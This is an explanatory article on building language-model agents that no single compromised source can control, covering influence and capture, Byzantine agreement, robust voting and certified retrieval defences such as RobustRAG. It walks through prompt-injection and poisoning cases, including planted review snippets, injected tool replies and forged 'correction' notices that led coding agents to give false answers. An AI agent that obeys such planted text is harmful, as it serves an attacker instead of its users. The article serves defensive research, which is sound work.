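# Designing agents that no single compromised input source can capture

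## What it means for one input to capture an agent

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model to plan and act as well as to answer. It keeps track of earlier steps, calls tools such as a web search, a mail client or a payment service, and often exchanges messages with other agents. Most of what it learns ends up in one running text that the model works from. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, points out that tool outputs typically enter this text without any explicit mark of how much to trust them. The developer is supposed to have the most authority, followed by the operator who runs the agent, then the user, and last the environment of web pages and files. Chu argues that in practice most agents treat text from the environment as if it had high authority. An outsider who can write some of that text may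 therefore be able to decide what the agent does next.

Information reaches an agent through four channels: retrieval, tool outputs, peer agents and sensors. Each channel can include several sources. A source is an origin that somebody could control without controlling the others, such as a single website, tool, agent or sensor. It counts as compromised once an attacker can choose its content.

Retrieval covers the documents an agent looks up. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) tested a research agent that writes reports from web searches. In emulated search results, they added one sentence praising a nonexistent restaurant to the snippet of a Reddit thread about eating out in Austin, Texas. The agent's report recommended the restaurant and cited the thread.

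*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an attack through tool output. A user wants a tutoring session booked, and text planted in the booking tool's reply steers the model into logging blood-pressure readings in a health tracker. Tool output and retrieved content can overlap. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) studies agents that search a mailbox with a tool, where a single malicious email can change the agent's answer or make it misuse its legitimate tools.

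Peer agents pass on errors they pick up elsewhere. In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (Wang and Mannby, 2026), an attacker misled a worker agent, which then reported its conclusion to a second agent that had not seen the original document. The second agent repeated the error in 751 of the 757 cases where the attack had fooled the worker. When it could see the original document, it made no errors. An attacker who targets a sensor may not need to touch any software. For example, someone who holds a lamp to the only thermometer in an automated greenhouse can make the vents open on a frosty night.

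### Influence and capture

Suppose a haulage firm's assistant has to say whether a bridge is open to lorries. It has five sources: the highway authority's web page, a local newspaper, a traffic-data service, another firm's routing agent and a roadside camera. The bridge is shut, and four of the sources show this. An attacker controls the fifth and wants the assistant to say the bridge is open.

Let $x_i$ be the content of source $i$, let $x_{-i}$ be the content of all the others, and let $f$ be the agent's entire procedure for getting from contents to an answer. To find the influence of source $i$, hold $x_{-i}$ fixed, run source $i$ through everything it could possibly contain, and take the largest change in the output:

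$$I_i(x_{-i}) = \max_{a,\,b}\; d\big(f(a, x_{-i}),\; f(b, x_{-i})\big)$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are any two contents the source could have, and $d$ measures how far apart two outputs are. For a yes-or-no answer, $d$ is 0 if the answers match and 1 if they differ, so influence is 0 or 1. A language model's answer often varies between runs. In that case, $f$ gives the probability of yes, and $d$ is the difference between two probabilities.

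Influence depends on what the other sources contain. If the assistant took a simple majority vote, one source would decide the answer when the other four split two against two, and would have no influence when the four agreed. Capture is a stronger condition. Source $i$ captures the agent if, for every $x_{-i}$ and every answer $y$, whoever controls the source can choose content $a$ such that $f(a, x_{-i}) = y$. No single source can capture an assistant that takes a majority vote over five sources. But if the assistant always deferred to the highway authority, anyone who broke into the authority's website could dictate its answer.

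Many agents follow neither rule. They put all the contents into one long text and let the model read it, so nobody has written $f$ down, and the number of sources is a poor guide to how the agent behaves. One source in the text can also contain claims about another. Wang and Mannby planted a single forged notice in a store of otherwise genuine files. The notice claimed to correct the true record, which was still in the store. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, gave the false answer on 172 of 180 questions. When several forged files repeated the falsehood without claiming to correct the record, Codex never gave the false answer, so it was not simply counting files. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accepted the same kind of correction 31 times in 180, so a source's influence depends on the agent reading it as well as on the text.

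Measured influence tends to fall between nothing and capture. Zhang and colleagues ran the snippet attack on several topics, including restaurants, antivirus software and investment advice. When the search returned the altered snippet, the planted name appeared in 38–51% of reports. This is not capture in the strict sense, but it would be enough to be useful to a dishonest advertiser. The result is also more worrying in one respect, because the attacker had less information than the definition allows. The definition lets an attacker read the other sources before choosing $a$, but this attacker wrote the text in advance, without knowing how the user would phrase the question or what the agent would search for.

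Researchers can't test everything a source might contain, so they estimate its influence from a few alterations. In *MESA*, Li, Domico and colleagues (2026) study groups of agents. They delete one link between two agents, or replace its messages with empty filler, and measure how far accuracy falls on ordinary tasks. The result is a lower bound on the link's influence, because an attacker could tamper with the link in other ways, and deleting it is seldom the most damaging. In their attack experiments, a fifth of the links accounted, on average, for more than half of the successful attacks, which suggests that influence is very uneven.

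### False information and injected instructions

Whoever controls the fifth source can deceive the assistant or command it. The compromised page might carry a false notice that the bridge reopened this morning, and the assistant would then do its job properly on a false premise. Or the page might contain an injected instruction telling the assistant to answer yes. In this attack, called prompt injection, the assistant may have no false belief about the bridge, but it obeys the wrong party.

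It can take very little work to feed an AI system false information. In *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, a BBC article of February 2026, Germain describes using one false web page to get both systems to tell anyone who asked that he could eat more hot dogs than any other technology journalist.

The distinction matters because a defence against one kind may do nothing about the other. A filter that looks for commands will find none in a forged road notice. Checking claims against the other four sources will catch the notice, but it won't stop an instruction to forward the user's mail, which makes no claim to check. Defences built for instructions instead restrict what a tool's output can make the agent do. Wang and Mannby found that an explicit instruction to automated readers failed everywhere they tried it, while forged records with no instruction in them succeeded, in some set-ups nearly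 every time.

Injected instructions are still an unsolved problem. That test used an instruction prepared in advance. Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind instead had a team of attacking agents search for wordings that worked, allowing up to 320 tries per scenario and switching off the defences outside the model. The most robust model they tested, Gemini 4 Argon, still carried out the attacker's request in 34% of scenarios.

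Resistance on one channel also does not carry over to another. Wang and Mannby delivered the same forged report, byte for byte, by two routes. Agents adopted it 85% of the time when it came as the result of a sub-agent they had called, and 46% of the time when it came as a message from a peer. Across 18 models, those that best resisted a peer's unsupported assertion tended to be the most easily deceived by a forged document (correlation −0.76), so a test on one channel is a poor guide to the others.

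### Limiting the effect instead of finding the attack

The methods engineers use to build systems that survive broken parts offer only partial protection against attackers. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) distinguishes faulty agents, which follow the protocol but may produce unreliable output, from adversarial agents, which may depart from it in any way. Further rounds of discussion may correct a faulty agent. In the formula, a random fault draws $a$ from some distribution, and the average change in the output matters. An adversary looks for the $a$ that changes the output most. If one text in a million flips the assistant's answer, a designer can ignore it when guarding against random faults, but has to assume that an attacker will find it.

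Detecting a compromised source and dropping it sometimes works, but there are several obstacles. Zhang and colleagues found that lightweight anomaly detection on the agent's inputs or outputs did not reliably detect the planted text. Discarding all user-written pages stopped the attack but made the reports worse. Authentication is of limited help because, as Li and colleagues note, it can establish who sent a message and that nobody altered it on the way, but not that the message is true.

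Harm can also spread through agents that are not compromised. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) describes a compromised trading agent whose sell orders lower a price. Every other agent that reads the price then sells, for reasons that are sound given what it can see. A defence that finds and isolates compromised agents does not stop this spread, because it has nothing to detect in the agents reading the price.

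The alternative is to build $f$ so that no single source has much influence, whether or not anyone notices the attack. The idea is older than language models. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, called it "separation of privilege" and explained that a lock that needs two keys is more robust than a lock that needs one. They credited R. Needham with pointing out its relevance to computers in 1973, and gave as examples bank safe-deposit boxes and the rule that two people must give the command to fire a nuclear weapon. When separate parties hold the keys, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to compromise what the lock protects. Levchenko (2017) reproduces this passage in *Principles*, written for a computer security course.

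A two-key rule stops one keyholder from opening the box, but it also lets either keyholder keep the box shut. That is fine when refusal is the safe outcome, as it is with missiles. But either error harms the haulage firm, because a false yes sends a lorry to a closed bridge and a false no sends it on a long detour. If every source had to agree before the assistant answered yes, any one of them could force a no. Agents that answer questions therefore need rules that limit a single source's power to force either answer.

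Three kinds of defence try to prevent capture by a single source. Redundancy combines reports from several sources on the same matter so that a minority cannot decide the result. Source weighting gives more say to sources estimated to be more reliable. Dependency regularization trains the model not to rely heavily on one input, either by penalizing such reliance or by removing or corrupting one input at a time. All three need a second source to fall back on. Where there is only one, such as a single mailbox or booking tool, the remaining option is to limit what it may decide. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of "least privilege" does this for programs by giving each one only the permissions its job requires, so that an error or a break-in does limited damage.

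### How researchers score a defence

An assistant that answers no to every question is useless, even though no source can influence it and nobody can capture it. So the first number to check is clean accuracy, which is how often the system is right when nothing is compromised. A defence that protects the system by discarding information will usually lower its clean accuracy.

The second number is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker obtains the answer or action they wanted. (Some papers report resistance instead, which is 100% minus the success rate.) It is only as informative as its denominator. Zhang and colleagues split the chance that a report mentions the planted name into two factors,

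$$\Pr[M] = \Pr[E]\cdot\Pr[M \mid E],$$

where $E$ is the event that the altered page reaches the agent at all and $M$ is the mention. The 38–51% quoted above is the second factor, so the rate over all runs is lower. Wang and Mannby count only questions that the agent answered correctly before the attack, which is sensible, but it leaves out the questions it would have got wrong anyway.

A success rate also depends on how hard the attacker tried. Gemini 4 Argon's was 13% after 150 tries and 34% at the full budget. The rate is even less informative when the attacker does not adjust to the defence at all. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) ran adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence, against 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (users' own attempts to get round a model's safeguards). Most of these defences had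 first reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks raised the rate above 90% for most of the 12. A low success rate from a fixed list of old attacks is therefore weak evidence that a defence works, and much of the literature on defending agents offers nothing better.

Certified robustness avoids this contest between attack and defence. It is a proof that no content from up to $k$ compromised sources can change the result: $f(x') = f(x)$ for every $x'$ that differs from $x$ in at most $k$ sources. No adaptive attack within that limit can succeed. For $k = 1$, this means showing that every source has zero influence on the question at hand. But the proof doesn't show that the answer is correct, so the useful measure is the number of questions whose answers are both correct and provably fixed. The guarantee also depends on counting sources by who controls them. If the haulage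 firm's assistant had drawn on five websites and the attacker had registered three of them, a proof for one compromised source would not cover the attack.

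## How many honest sources it takes to outvote a compromised one

Suppose the automated greenhouse has five thermometers instead of one, and they read 20, 21, 21, 22 and 23 degrees. The controller needs a single temperature. The mean is 21.4, and the median, which is the middle reading when all five are sorted, is 21. The choice between them hardly matters when no thermometer is compromised. But if an attacker makes the last thermometer report 1000, the mean jumps to 216.8 while the median stays at 21.

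Anyone who looked at the log would notice a reading of 1000. The more serious problem is that the attacker can set the mean to any value, which is capture in the strict sense. The other four readings add up to 84, so an attacker who wants a mean of 30 reports 5 × 30 − 84 = 66, and one who wants a mean of 5 reports −59. The attacker doesn't need to know the other readings exactly, because misjudging their sum by 5 degrees moves the mean only 1 degree off target.

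Giving the sources unequal weights does not help. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, studied groups of computers that train a model together by sending proposed updates to a central server, which averages them. ("Byzantine" is the engineering term for a component that may behave in any way whatever, including maliciously.) They proved that one bad computer can dictate the result of any weighted sum in which its weight is not zero. If source $i$ has weight $\lambda_i$ and the attacker holds source $n$ and wants the output $U$, the attacker reports

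$$x_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n}\Big(U - \sum_{i<n}\lambda_i x_i\Big).$$

A smaller weight only means that the attacker has to report a more extreme number.

A controller can limit the damage by forcing every reading into the range from 0 to 50. The attacker can then move the mean only between 16.8 and 26.8, though that may still be enough to open the vents. The median, by contrast, is 21 whatever the fifth thermometer reports. If the honest readings were more spread out, say 18, 20, 22 and 24, the attacker could move the median only between 20 and 22.

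### The breakdown point

Statisticians measure this kind of resistance by a rule's breakdown point. *Robustness, breakdown points, and 1-dimensional location M-estimators* (2003), a set of MIT course notes, defines it as the largest share of the readings that somebody can replace with arbitrary values while the output stays within fixed bounds. The mean has a breakdown point of 0, while the median of $n = 2k+1$ readings has a breakdown point of $k/n$, which is 2/5 for five thermometers.

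An attacker who controls two of the thermometers, the one reading 20 and one of those reading 21, can set both to 1000. The five readings are then 21, 22, 23, 1000 and 1000, and the median is 23. That is two degrees too high, but it is still a temperature that an honest thermometer reported. If the attacker also sets the thermometer reading 23 to 1000, the readings are 21, 22, 1000, 1000 and 1000, and the median is 1000.

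No sensible rule for combining readings can tolerate half of them being bad. The MIT notes prove this for every rule where adding a constant to all the readings adds the same constant to the output. Suppose four thermometers in a greenhouse read 20, 20, 60 and 60 degrees, and two of them are compromised. The true temperature could be either 20 or 60. The rule gives the same output in both cases, so it must be off by at least 20 degrees in one of them, and the attacker can make the gap between the two pairs of readings as wide as they like.

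*Robust statistics*, a lecture course (Loh, 2023), calls the breakdown point "a very rough notion", which is a fair warning for security. The breakdown point guarantees only that the output stays within bounds, and those bounds may be too wide. If the vents open at 22.5 degrees, the attacker who controls two thermometers has opened them even though the median has not broken down.

Some reports consist of several numbers, such as a position on a map, and have no obvious middle value. One could choose the report with the smallest total squared distance to all the others, but Blanchard and colleagues show that this tolerates only one compromised source. If there are two, one can report a distant point, which pulls the average of all the reports towards it, and the other can report that average and be chosen. Their rule, Krum, scores each report by its distance to only its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours,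 where $f$ now stands for the number of compromised sources instead of the agent's procedure. Krum needs $n > 2f+2$, so guarding against one compromised source takes five sources, whereas the median of single numbers needs only three. Krum also requires the honest reports to be fairly close together.

### How large a lead is safe

The breakdown point is no help with a yes-or-no question, because the answer always stays within bounds. What matters there is how far the winning answer leads. Suppose it has $a$ votes and the runner-up has $b$. An attacker who switches a vote from the winner to the runner-up narrows the lead by 2, and one who switches it to some third answer narrows it by 1, as *Run-Off Election* (2023) sets out in proving a similar guarantee. In the worst case all $f$ votes go from the winner to the runner-up, so the winner is safe when

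$$a - f > b + f, \quad\text{that is,}\quad a - b > 2f.$$

If the rule breaks ties in the winner's favour, a lead of exactly $2f$ is enough. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, proved this version for attacks on training data. They split a training set into parts, trained a classifier on each part and let the classifiers vote, so inserting or removing one image could change at most one vote. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, they proved that at least half of the test images would keep their predicted labels after nine insertions or removals.

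Sometimes an attacker can add votes but can't change existing ones, for example by publishing a new web page. The winner then keeps all its votes and the runner-up gains at most $f$, so a lead of more than $f$ is enough to guarantee the result. Xiang, Wu and colleagues measured how much this restriction on the attacker matters in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024). They had a model answer multiple-choice questions from ten retrieved passages, one passage at a time, and took a majority vote. An added passage pushes the lowest-ranked one out of the top ten, so they counted the lead among the nine that were certain to remain. The answer was correct and provably safe from being changed for 71% of questions when the attacker could add one passage, and for 59% when the attacker could rewrite any one of the ten.

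The same counting shows how many sources a vote needs. If all $n-f$ honest sources give the right answer, they win when $n - f > f$, so the smallest number that works is $2f+1$. Three sources can outvote one compromised source, and five can outvote two. But honest sources also make mistakes. If $e$ of them are wrong and $s$ have nothing to say on the matter, the right answer is certain to win only when

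$$n > 2(f+e) + s.$$

So an honest mistake can reduce the correct answer's lead by two votes, as much as a break-in can, while a silent source reduces it by one. The haulage firm's five sources can still outvote one attacker and one out-of-date newspaper. If the roadside camera is also down, the vote may be tied two against two.

The assistant sees the votes only after any attack, but it can still apply the margin rule. If the votes stand at four to one for "shut", the lead is 3 and changing any one vote back would not alter the result, though at three to two it might. A cautious firm could therefore let the assistant act on a lead of 3 or more and refer closer votes to a person. However, an attacker with one source could then sometimes force a delay by turning a four-to-one vote into three to two.

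### Detecting a false report and correcting it

With only two sources, such as the highway authority's page and the camera, the assistant can tell that they disagree but not which one is wrong. Suppose the page lists the bridge as open and the camera shows it shut. Either the bridge is shut and somebody has altered the page, or the bridge is open and somebody has tampered with the camera. The assistant receives the same two reports in both cases, so no rule for combining them can be right in both.

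A third source settles the matter, as long as at most one of the three is compromised and the honest ones are right. Anything that two of the three report must come from at least one honest source. Fagiolini and Bicchi (2011), in *Logical Consensus for Distributed and Robust Intrusion Detection*, use this rule in a network of observers that pass on alarms about intruders. In their example, an observer that cannot see the area itself raises the alarm only if two of three others report it:

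$$(x_1 \wedge x_2) \vee (x_1 \wedge x_3) \vee (x_2 \wedge x_3).$$

Here each $x_i$ is true if observer $i$ reports an intruder, $\wedge$ means "and" and $\vee$ means "or". With $f$ faulty observers, the rule requires $f+1$ matching reports, and according to the paper, $2f+1$ reports in total are necessary and sufficient.

Detecting a false report takes fewer sources than correcting one. Among $f+1$ sources at least one is honest, so if they all agree, the answer is right, and if they disagree, there is a problem. Detection is often enough for a payment, which can wait while somebody checks. It is less useful to the greenhouse controller, because leaving the vents as they are is also a decision.

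### When several agents have to agree

So far, one trusted program has collected and counted the reports. Lecture slides from the University of Wisconsin give the same argument for $2f+1$ duplicated computer parts, $f$ faulty and $f+1$ good, followed by the question of what happens if a faulty part gives each voter a different result. A single counter does not have this problem, which arises when several agents count separately and must reach the same decision, for example when two lorries in a convoy have separate routing agents.

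Lamport recalls that people generally assumed three processors could tolerate a fault in one of them, until *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980) showed that they cannot. The same three researchers retold the result in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982) as a story about an army. A commander sends an order to his lieutenants, and any of them, including the commander, may be a traitor. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent. The messages are "oral", which means that a traitor can say anything, including lies about what someone else said.

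Suppose a loyal commander orders two lieutenants to attack, but Lieutenant 2 is a traitor and tells Lieutenant 1 that the order was to retreat. Lieutenant 1 must attack, because a loyal commander told him to.

Now suppose that the commander is the traitor. He tells Lieutenant 1 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat, and Lieutenant 2 honestly passes on what he heard. Lieutenant 1 has received exactly the same messages as before: "attack" from the commander and a report of "retreat" from his colleague. He cannot tell the two situations apart, so he must attack again. By the same reasoning Lieutenant 2, who heard "retreat" from the commander, must retreat whatever Lieutenant 1 tells him. Two loyal lieutenants have now done opposite things, so no method works for three generals with one traitor. (Lamport and colleagues warn that informal arguments like this one often go wrong in this field, and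 refer readers to a rigorous proof.)

The result extends to larger armies. If some method let $3f$ generals cope with $f$ traitors, three generals could use it by each simulating $f$ of them. One traitor among the three would control only $f$ of the simulated generals, so the three could cope with one traitor, which is impossible. Agreement by oral messages therefore needs at least $3f+1$ generals.

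If one of four generals is a traitor, the other three can still agree on an order. The commander sends his order to three lieutenants, each lieutenant tells the other two what he received, and each follows the majority of the three orders he holds. If a lieutenant is the traitor, each loyal lieutenant holds two true copies and at most one false one. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants hold the same three orders, so they make the same choice. This takes 9 messages. With seven generals and two traitors it takes 156, because the lieutenants must also check what each of them says about the others.

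Unforgeable signatures make the problem easier. If a commander signs two different orders, the lieutenants can detect this by comparing them and then follow a fixed rule, such as retreating. Lamport gives the threshold with signatures as $2f+1$. Signatures ensure that everyone has the same list of reports, but a majority of those reports must still be honest. He adds that very simple signatures are enough against random faults. An attacker would forge those, so agents that face an attacker need cryptographic signatures.

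The signed method also assumes that the generals can tell when a message is missing. On an ordinary network, a server that has not replied may be compromised or just slow. Slides from the University of Washington describe a design with $3f+1$ servers in which a client waits for $2f+1$ matching replies. Any two groups of that size share at least $f+1$ servers, so at least one shared server is honest and would not confirm two conflicting records.

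An assistant whose own code collects and counts the reports needs at least $2f+1$ sources to outvote $f$ compromised ones. The code must be trustworthy, as Blanchard and colleagues assume of their central server. Adding agents is no substitute for adding sources. Lamport and colleagues point out that an agreement method guarantees only that every processor uses the same input, which may be nonsense if the device that supplied it is faulty. Four agents that have all read the same false road notice can agree and still send the lorry to a closed bridge.

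### The chance of losing the majority

The thresholds say what happens for a given $f$, but not how likely that $f$ is. Suppose an attacker has a 0.1 chance of compromising each of the five sources, independently of the others. The chance that at least three are compromised is

$$10(0.1)^3(0.9)^2 + 5(0.1)^4(0.9) + (0.1)^5 \approx 0.0086,$$

or about 1 in 117. The 10 is the number of ways to choose three sources out of five, and the 5 is the number of ways to choose four. A single source would fail one time in ten. The same calculation for other numbers of sources gives:

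| Sources | Chance that at least one is compromised | Chance that a majority is compromised |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.028 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.0086 |
| 7 | 0.52 | 0.0027 |

The middle column applies to an agent that any one source can capture, such as one that takes a plain average. Adding sources makes such an agent less safe because an attacker has more sources to compromise. With a majority vote, extra sources help only if each is more likely to be honest than compromised. If each had a 0.6 chance of being compromised, most of five sources would be compromised 68% of the time, which is worse than the 60% risk of relying on one.

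### What the counting assumes

All the thresholds need a bound on $f$ that comes from outside the vote, because a four-to-one split looks the same whether the one source is false or the four are. Xiang and colleagues mostly test one malicious passage in ten, reasoning that the search engine is trustworthy and an attacker is unlikely to control all the top results. That is plausible for a popular question but less so for one that only a few pages discuss.

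The figure of 0.0086 also depends on the sources being compromised independently. If all five ran on one company's servers, and the attacker had a 0.1 chance of breaking into those servers, the chance of losing the majority would be 0.1 again.

The sources must also address the same question. If a newspaper correctly reports that the bridge is open to cars, its report will look like a vote for sending the lorry. When sensors on a vehicle measure different things, such as speed and position, the number needed follows a different rule.

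Finally, the counter must recognize when two answers are the same. This is easy for "open" and "shut", and for temperatures if every thermometer uses the same scale. It is harder for free text. Xiang and colleagues found that plain voting does badly there because it treats "Mount Everest" and "The highest mountain is named Everest" as different answers. Giving all the reports to a language model and asking it what most of them say would handle the differences in wording, but the model would no longer be a trusted counter, since one report can change how it interprets the rest.

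## Answering from each retrieved document separately, then combining the answers

Combining answers by vote requires several separate answers, but most systems that look things up produce only one. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program called a retriever finds documents relevant to a question, and a language model writes an answer with those documents in its prompt. The retriever usually converts the question and every stored passage into vectors, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and returns the $k$ passages whose vectors are closest to the question's. The model then generates one answer from a single prompt containing all $k$ passages.

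The model's representation of each word depends on the words before it, so a sentence in one document can change how the model reads the next document. Suppose the haulage firm's assistant retrieves ten pages about a bridge's weight limit. Nine give it as 18 tonnes. The tenth, which an attacker wrote, gives it as 44 tonnes and adds that any page listing 18 is out of date. The tenth page would lose a vote nine to one, but if all ten pages are in the same prompt, it may persuade the model to disregard the others, much as a single forged correction persuaded Codex in Wang and Mannby's tests.

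PoisonedRAG, published by Zou and colleagues in 2024, set the pattern for research on this problem. The attacker picks a question and a wrong answer, then adds several passages to the collection. The attack succeeds if the retriever returns them for that question and the model gives the wrong answer after reading them. PoisonedRAG is now mostly a baseline that newer attacks beat. In *Logic Hijacking of RAG*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) limited it to one passage per question against Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. It succeeded on 34% of questions from Natural Questions (single-fact questions about Wikipedia), 33% from HotpotQA (questions meant to need several documents) and 14% from MS MARCO (web searches). Their own single-document attack succeeded on 82%, 82% and 40%.

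### Counting keywords

RobustRAG, the defence that Xiang and colleagues first released in 2024, runs the model once per document, giving it only the question and that document. The model replies "I don't know" if it finds nothing relevant. This isolation means that false statements, injected instructions or anything else on an attacker's page can spoil only the answer drawn from that page.

The harder step is combining free-text answers, since a plain vote fails when the wording differs. RobustRAG counts keywords instead. It drops the "I don't know" replies and calls the number of remaining answers $n$. From each answer it extracts the informative words, such as nouns, names and numbers, along with phrases made of neighbouring informative words. A keyword counts once per answer, so an attacker gains nothing by repeating it. RobustRAG then keeps every keyword whose count is at least

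$$\mu = \min(\alpha n, \beta).$$

Finally, it sorts the remaining keywords alphabetically and gives them to the same model, along with the question but none of the documents. The model writes the final answer from this list.

For short answers the default settings are $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\beta = 3$. Suppose that, of the ten pages about the bridge, three don't mention a weight limit, six lead to the answer "18 tonnes", and the attacker's page leads to "44 tonnes". Seven pages produce an answer, so the threshold is $0.2 \times 7 = 1.4$. "18 tonnes" passes with a count of 6, and "44 tonnes" fails with a count of 1. The cap $\beta$ only matters when more than 15 documents produce an answer. It stops the threshold from rising so high that it filters out correct but less common keywords.

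The attacker can still influence the answer. If one honest page misprints the limit as 24 tonnes, that keyword has a count of 1 and would normally be left out of the final list. The attacker can write a page that also leads to "24 tonnes", which raises the count to 2 and gets the keyword into the list. The model then has to choose between 18 and 24, and the list doesn't show that five pages gave 18 and only two gave 24.

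### Adding up next-token probabilities

Keyword lists lose too much information when the answer is a paragraph, so RobustRAG instead combines the documents while the model is writing. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time by assigning a probability to every possible next token. RobustRAG gets these probabilities for each document separately and adds them up for each token. If the highest total exceeds the second highest by more than a set amount $\eta$, RobustRAG adds the top token to the answer. Otherwise it adds the token the model would have chosen with no documents. It then repeats the process for the next token.

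Averages did badly with the greenhouse thermometers because a compromised thermometer could report any number. A probability has to lie between 0 and 1, so a compromised document can add at most 1 to any token's total. Let $A$ and $B$ be the totals of the top two tokens from the honest documents alone, and let the attacker add $f$ documents. The result at each token then depends on the lead, $A - B$:

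- If $A - B > \eta + f$, RobustRAG always writes the leading token.
- If $|\eta - f| < A - B \le \eta + f$, the attacker can switch between the leading token and the one the model would choose from memory, but can't introduce a third.
- If $0 < A - B \le \eta - f$, RobustRAG always writes the token from memory.

Outside these cases, the attacker may be able to insert any token. With $\eta = 0$ and one added document, the leading token is safe if its lead is more than 1. This is the same margin as in voting with added votes, except that votes can be fractional.

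A large $\eta$ therefore makes the output easier to protect. Once $\eta$ is at least $f$, the attacker can never insert a token of their own. But a larger $\eta$ also makes the model take more of its words from memory, which defeats the purpose of retrieval if the documents contain something the model doesn't know.

### What the certificate covers

To certify an answer, Xiang and colleagues have to account for every page an attacker could write, and RobustRAG reduces these infinitely many pages to a manageable number of outcomes. For keywords, the procedure starts from the honest documents that are certain to remain after an attack. For each $j$ from 0 to $f$, it assumes that $j$ of the attacker's documents produce an answer and recalculates the threshold as $\mu' = \min(\alpha(n+j), \beta)$, where $n$ now counts only honest answers. Keywords with an honest count of at least $\mu'$ always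 stay, and those with a count below $\mu' - j$ can never get in. The attacker can determine whether each of the remaining keywords is included, so the procedure tries every combination of them, runs the model on each resulting list and records the worst answer.

Fifteen keywords in between already give 32,768 combinations. If there are more than 15, the procedure stops and scores the question as zero. For token probabilities, it instead follows a tree of partial answers, branching wherever the attacker could switch between two tokens and stopping if the attacker could insert a third.

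Running the procedure requires knowing the correct answer and which documents are uncompromised. It can measure how well the defence protects a set of test questions, but the haulage firm can't use it to check whether today's answer about the bridge is safe.

The results below are for Llama 2 7B with ten retrieved passages and an attacker who can add one. Ordinary RAG has a certified accuracy of zero throughout. The biography scores are a language model's grades out of 100, and the other figures are percentages of questions.

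| Task and method of combining | Ordinary RAG, no attack | RobustRAG, no attack | RobustRAG, certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, multiple choice (vote) | 79 | 78 | 69 |
| RealtimeQA, short answers (keywords) | 61 | 64 | 34 |
| RealtimeQA, short answers (probabilities) | 61 | 61 | 31 |
| Natural Questions (keywords) | 57 | 56 | 31 |
| Natural Questions (probabilities) | 57 | 53 | 36 |
| Biographies (keywords) | 71.8 | 62.2 | 46.4 |
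| Biographies (probabilities, $\eta = 4$) | 71.8 | 62.4 | 41.6 |

Isolation lowers clean accuracy only slightly on short answers and by about ten points on biographies. The differences of three or four points mean little, because each question set had only 100 questions (50 for biographies). Llama 2 is also very old, so the absolute numbers are a poor guide to how a current model would perform.

On RealtimeQA, certified accuracy falls from 69% on multiple choice to 34% on short answers. Both formats ask about current events, so most of the difference probably comes from the form of the answer. An attacker can add only one vote to a multiple-choice count, but when answers are combined through keywords, the attacker can choose among many final keyword lists, and the model has to answer correctly from all of them.

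The certificate is even weaker if the attacker can rewrite an existing passage. With Mistral 7B, another small open model, certified accuracy for short RealtimeQA answers fell from 38% to 28% when combining keywords. On Natural Questions, it fell from 29% to 13% when combining probabilities.

Certified accuracy is a lower limit, and RobustRAG did much better against the attacks that Xiang and colleagues ran. On short RealtimeQA answers, an injected instruction succeeded 97% of the time against ordinary RAG with Llama 2, and the model answered 1% of questions correctly. Keyword counting cut the attack success rate to 12% and raised accuracy to 64%. But the injected instruction was fixed and not tailored to RobustRAG, so accuracy under the strongest possible attack could be anywhere from the certified 34% to the measured 64%.

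The model has to run ten times, but each run is shorter because it reads only one passage. RobustRAG took between 1.16 and 3.65 times as long as ordinary RAG.

### Reading documents in groups

A single passage sometimes contains too little for a good answer, so RobustRAG can put several passages in each prompt, as long as no passage appears in more than one prompt. With Mistral, combining probabilities from single-passage prompts lowered clean accuracy on RealtimeQA by seven points, and reading the passages three at a time recovered all seven. Grouping also reduced the number of votes from ten to four. One compromised passage makes its whole group unreliable, so two compromised passages in different groups can tie the vote.

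*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) looks for a majority among overlapping groups of documents before the model writes anything. It retrieves $K$ documents and forms every possible group of $n$. It represents each group by joining its documents' vectors, then measures the angle between every pair of groups. For each group, it finds the smallest angle that takes in more than half of all groups. It selects the group for which this angle is smallest, on the reasoning that such a group sits among the uncompromised majority. The model receives a weighted average of that group's document vectors, with more weight on those closest to the question.

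A group is clean only if all $n$ of its documents are. If $\varepsilon$ of the $K$ documents are poisoned, there are $\binom{K-\varepsilon}{n}$ clean groups, where $\binom{K}{n}$ is the number of ways to choose $n$ documents from $K$. The clean groups are in the majority when

$$\binom{K-\varepsilon}{n} > \frac{1}{2}\binom{K}{n}.$$

For ten documents this gives:

| Documents per group | All groups | Clean groups, one poisoned document | Clean groups, two poisoned documents | Poisoned documents tolerated |
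|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 4 |
| 2 | 45 | 36 | 28 | 2 |
| 3 | 120 | 84 | 56 | 1 |
| 4 | 210 | 126 | 70 | 1 |
| 5 | 252 | 126 | 56 | 0 |

Ten retrieved documents can form 120 groups of three. One poisoned document leaves 84 of those groups clean, which is still a majority, but a second leaves only 56. With groups of two, 28 of the 45 groups remain clean after two documents are poisoned. With groups of five, each document appears in exactly half of the groups, so one poisoned document is enough to eliminate the clean majority.

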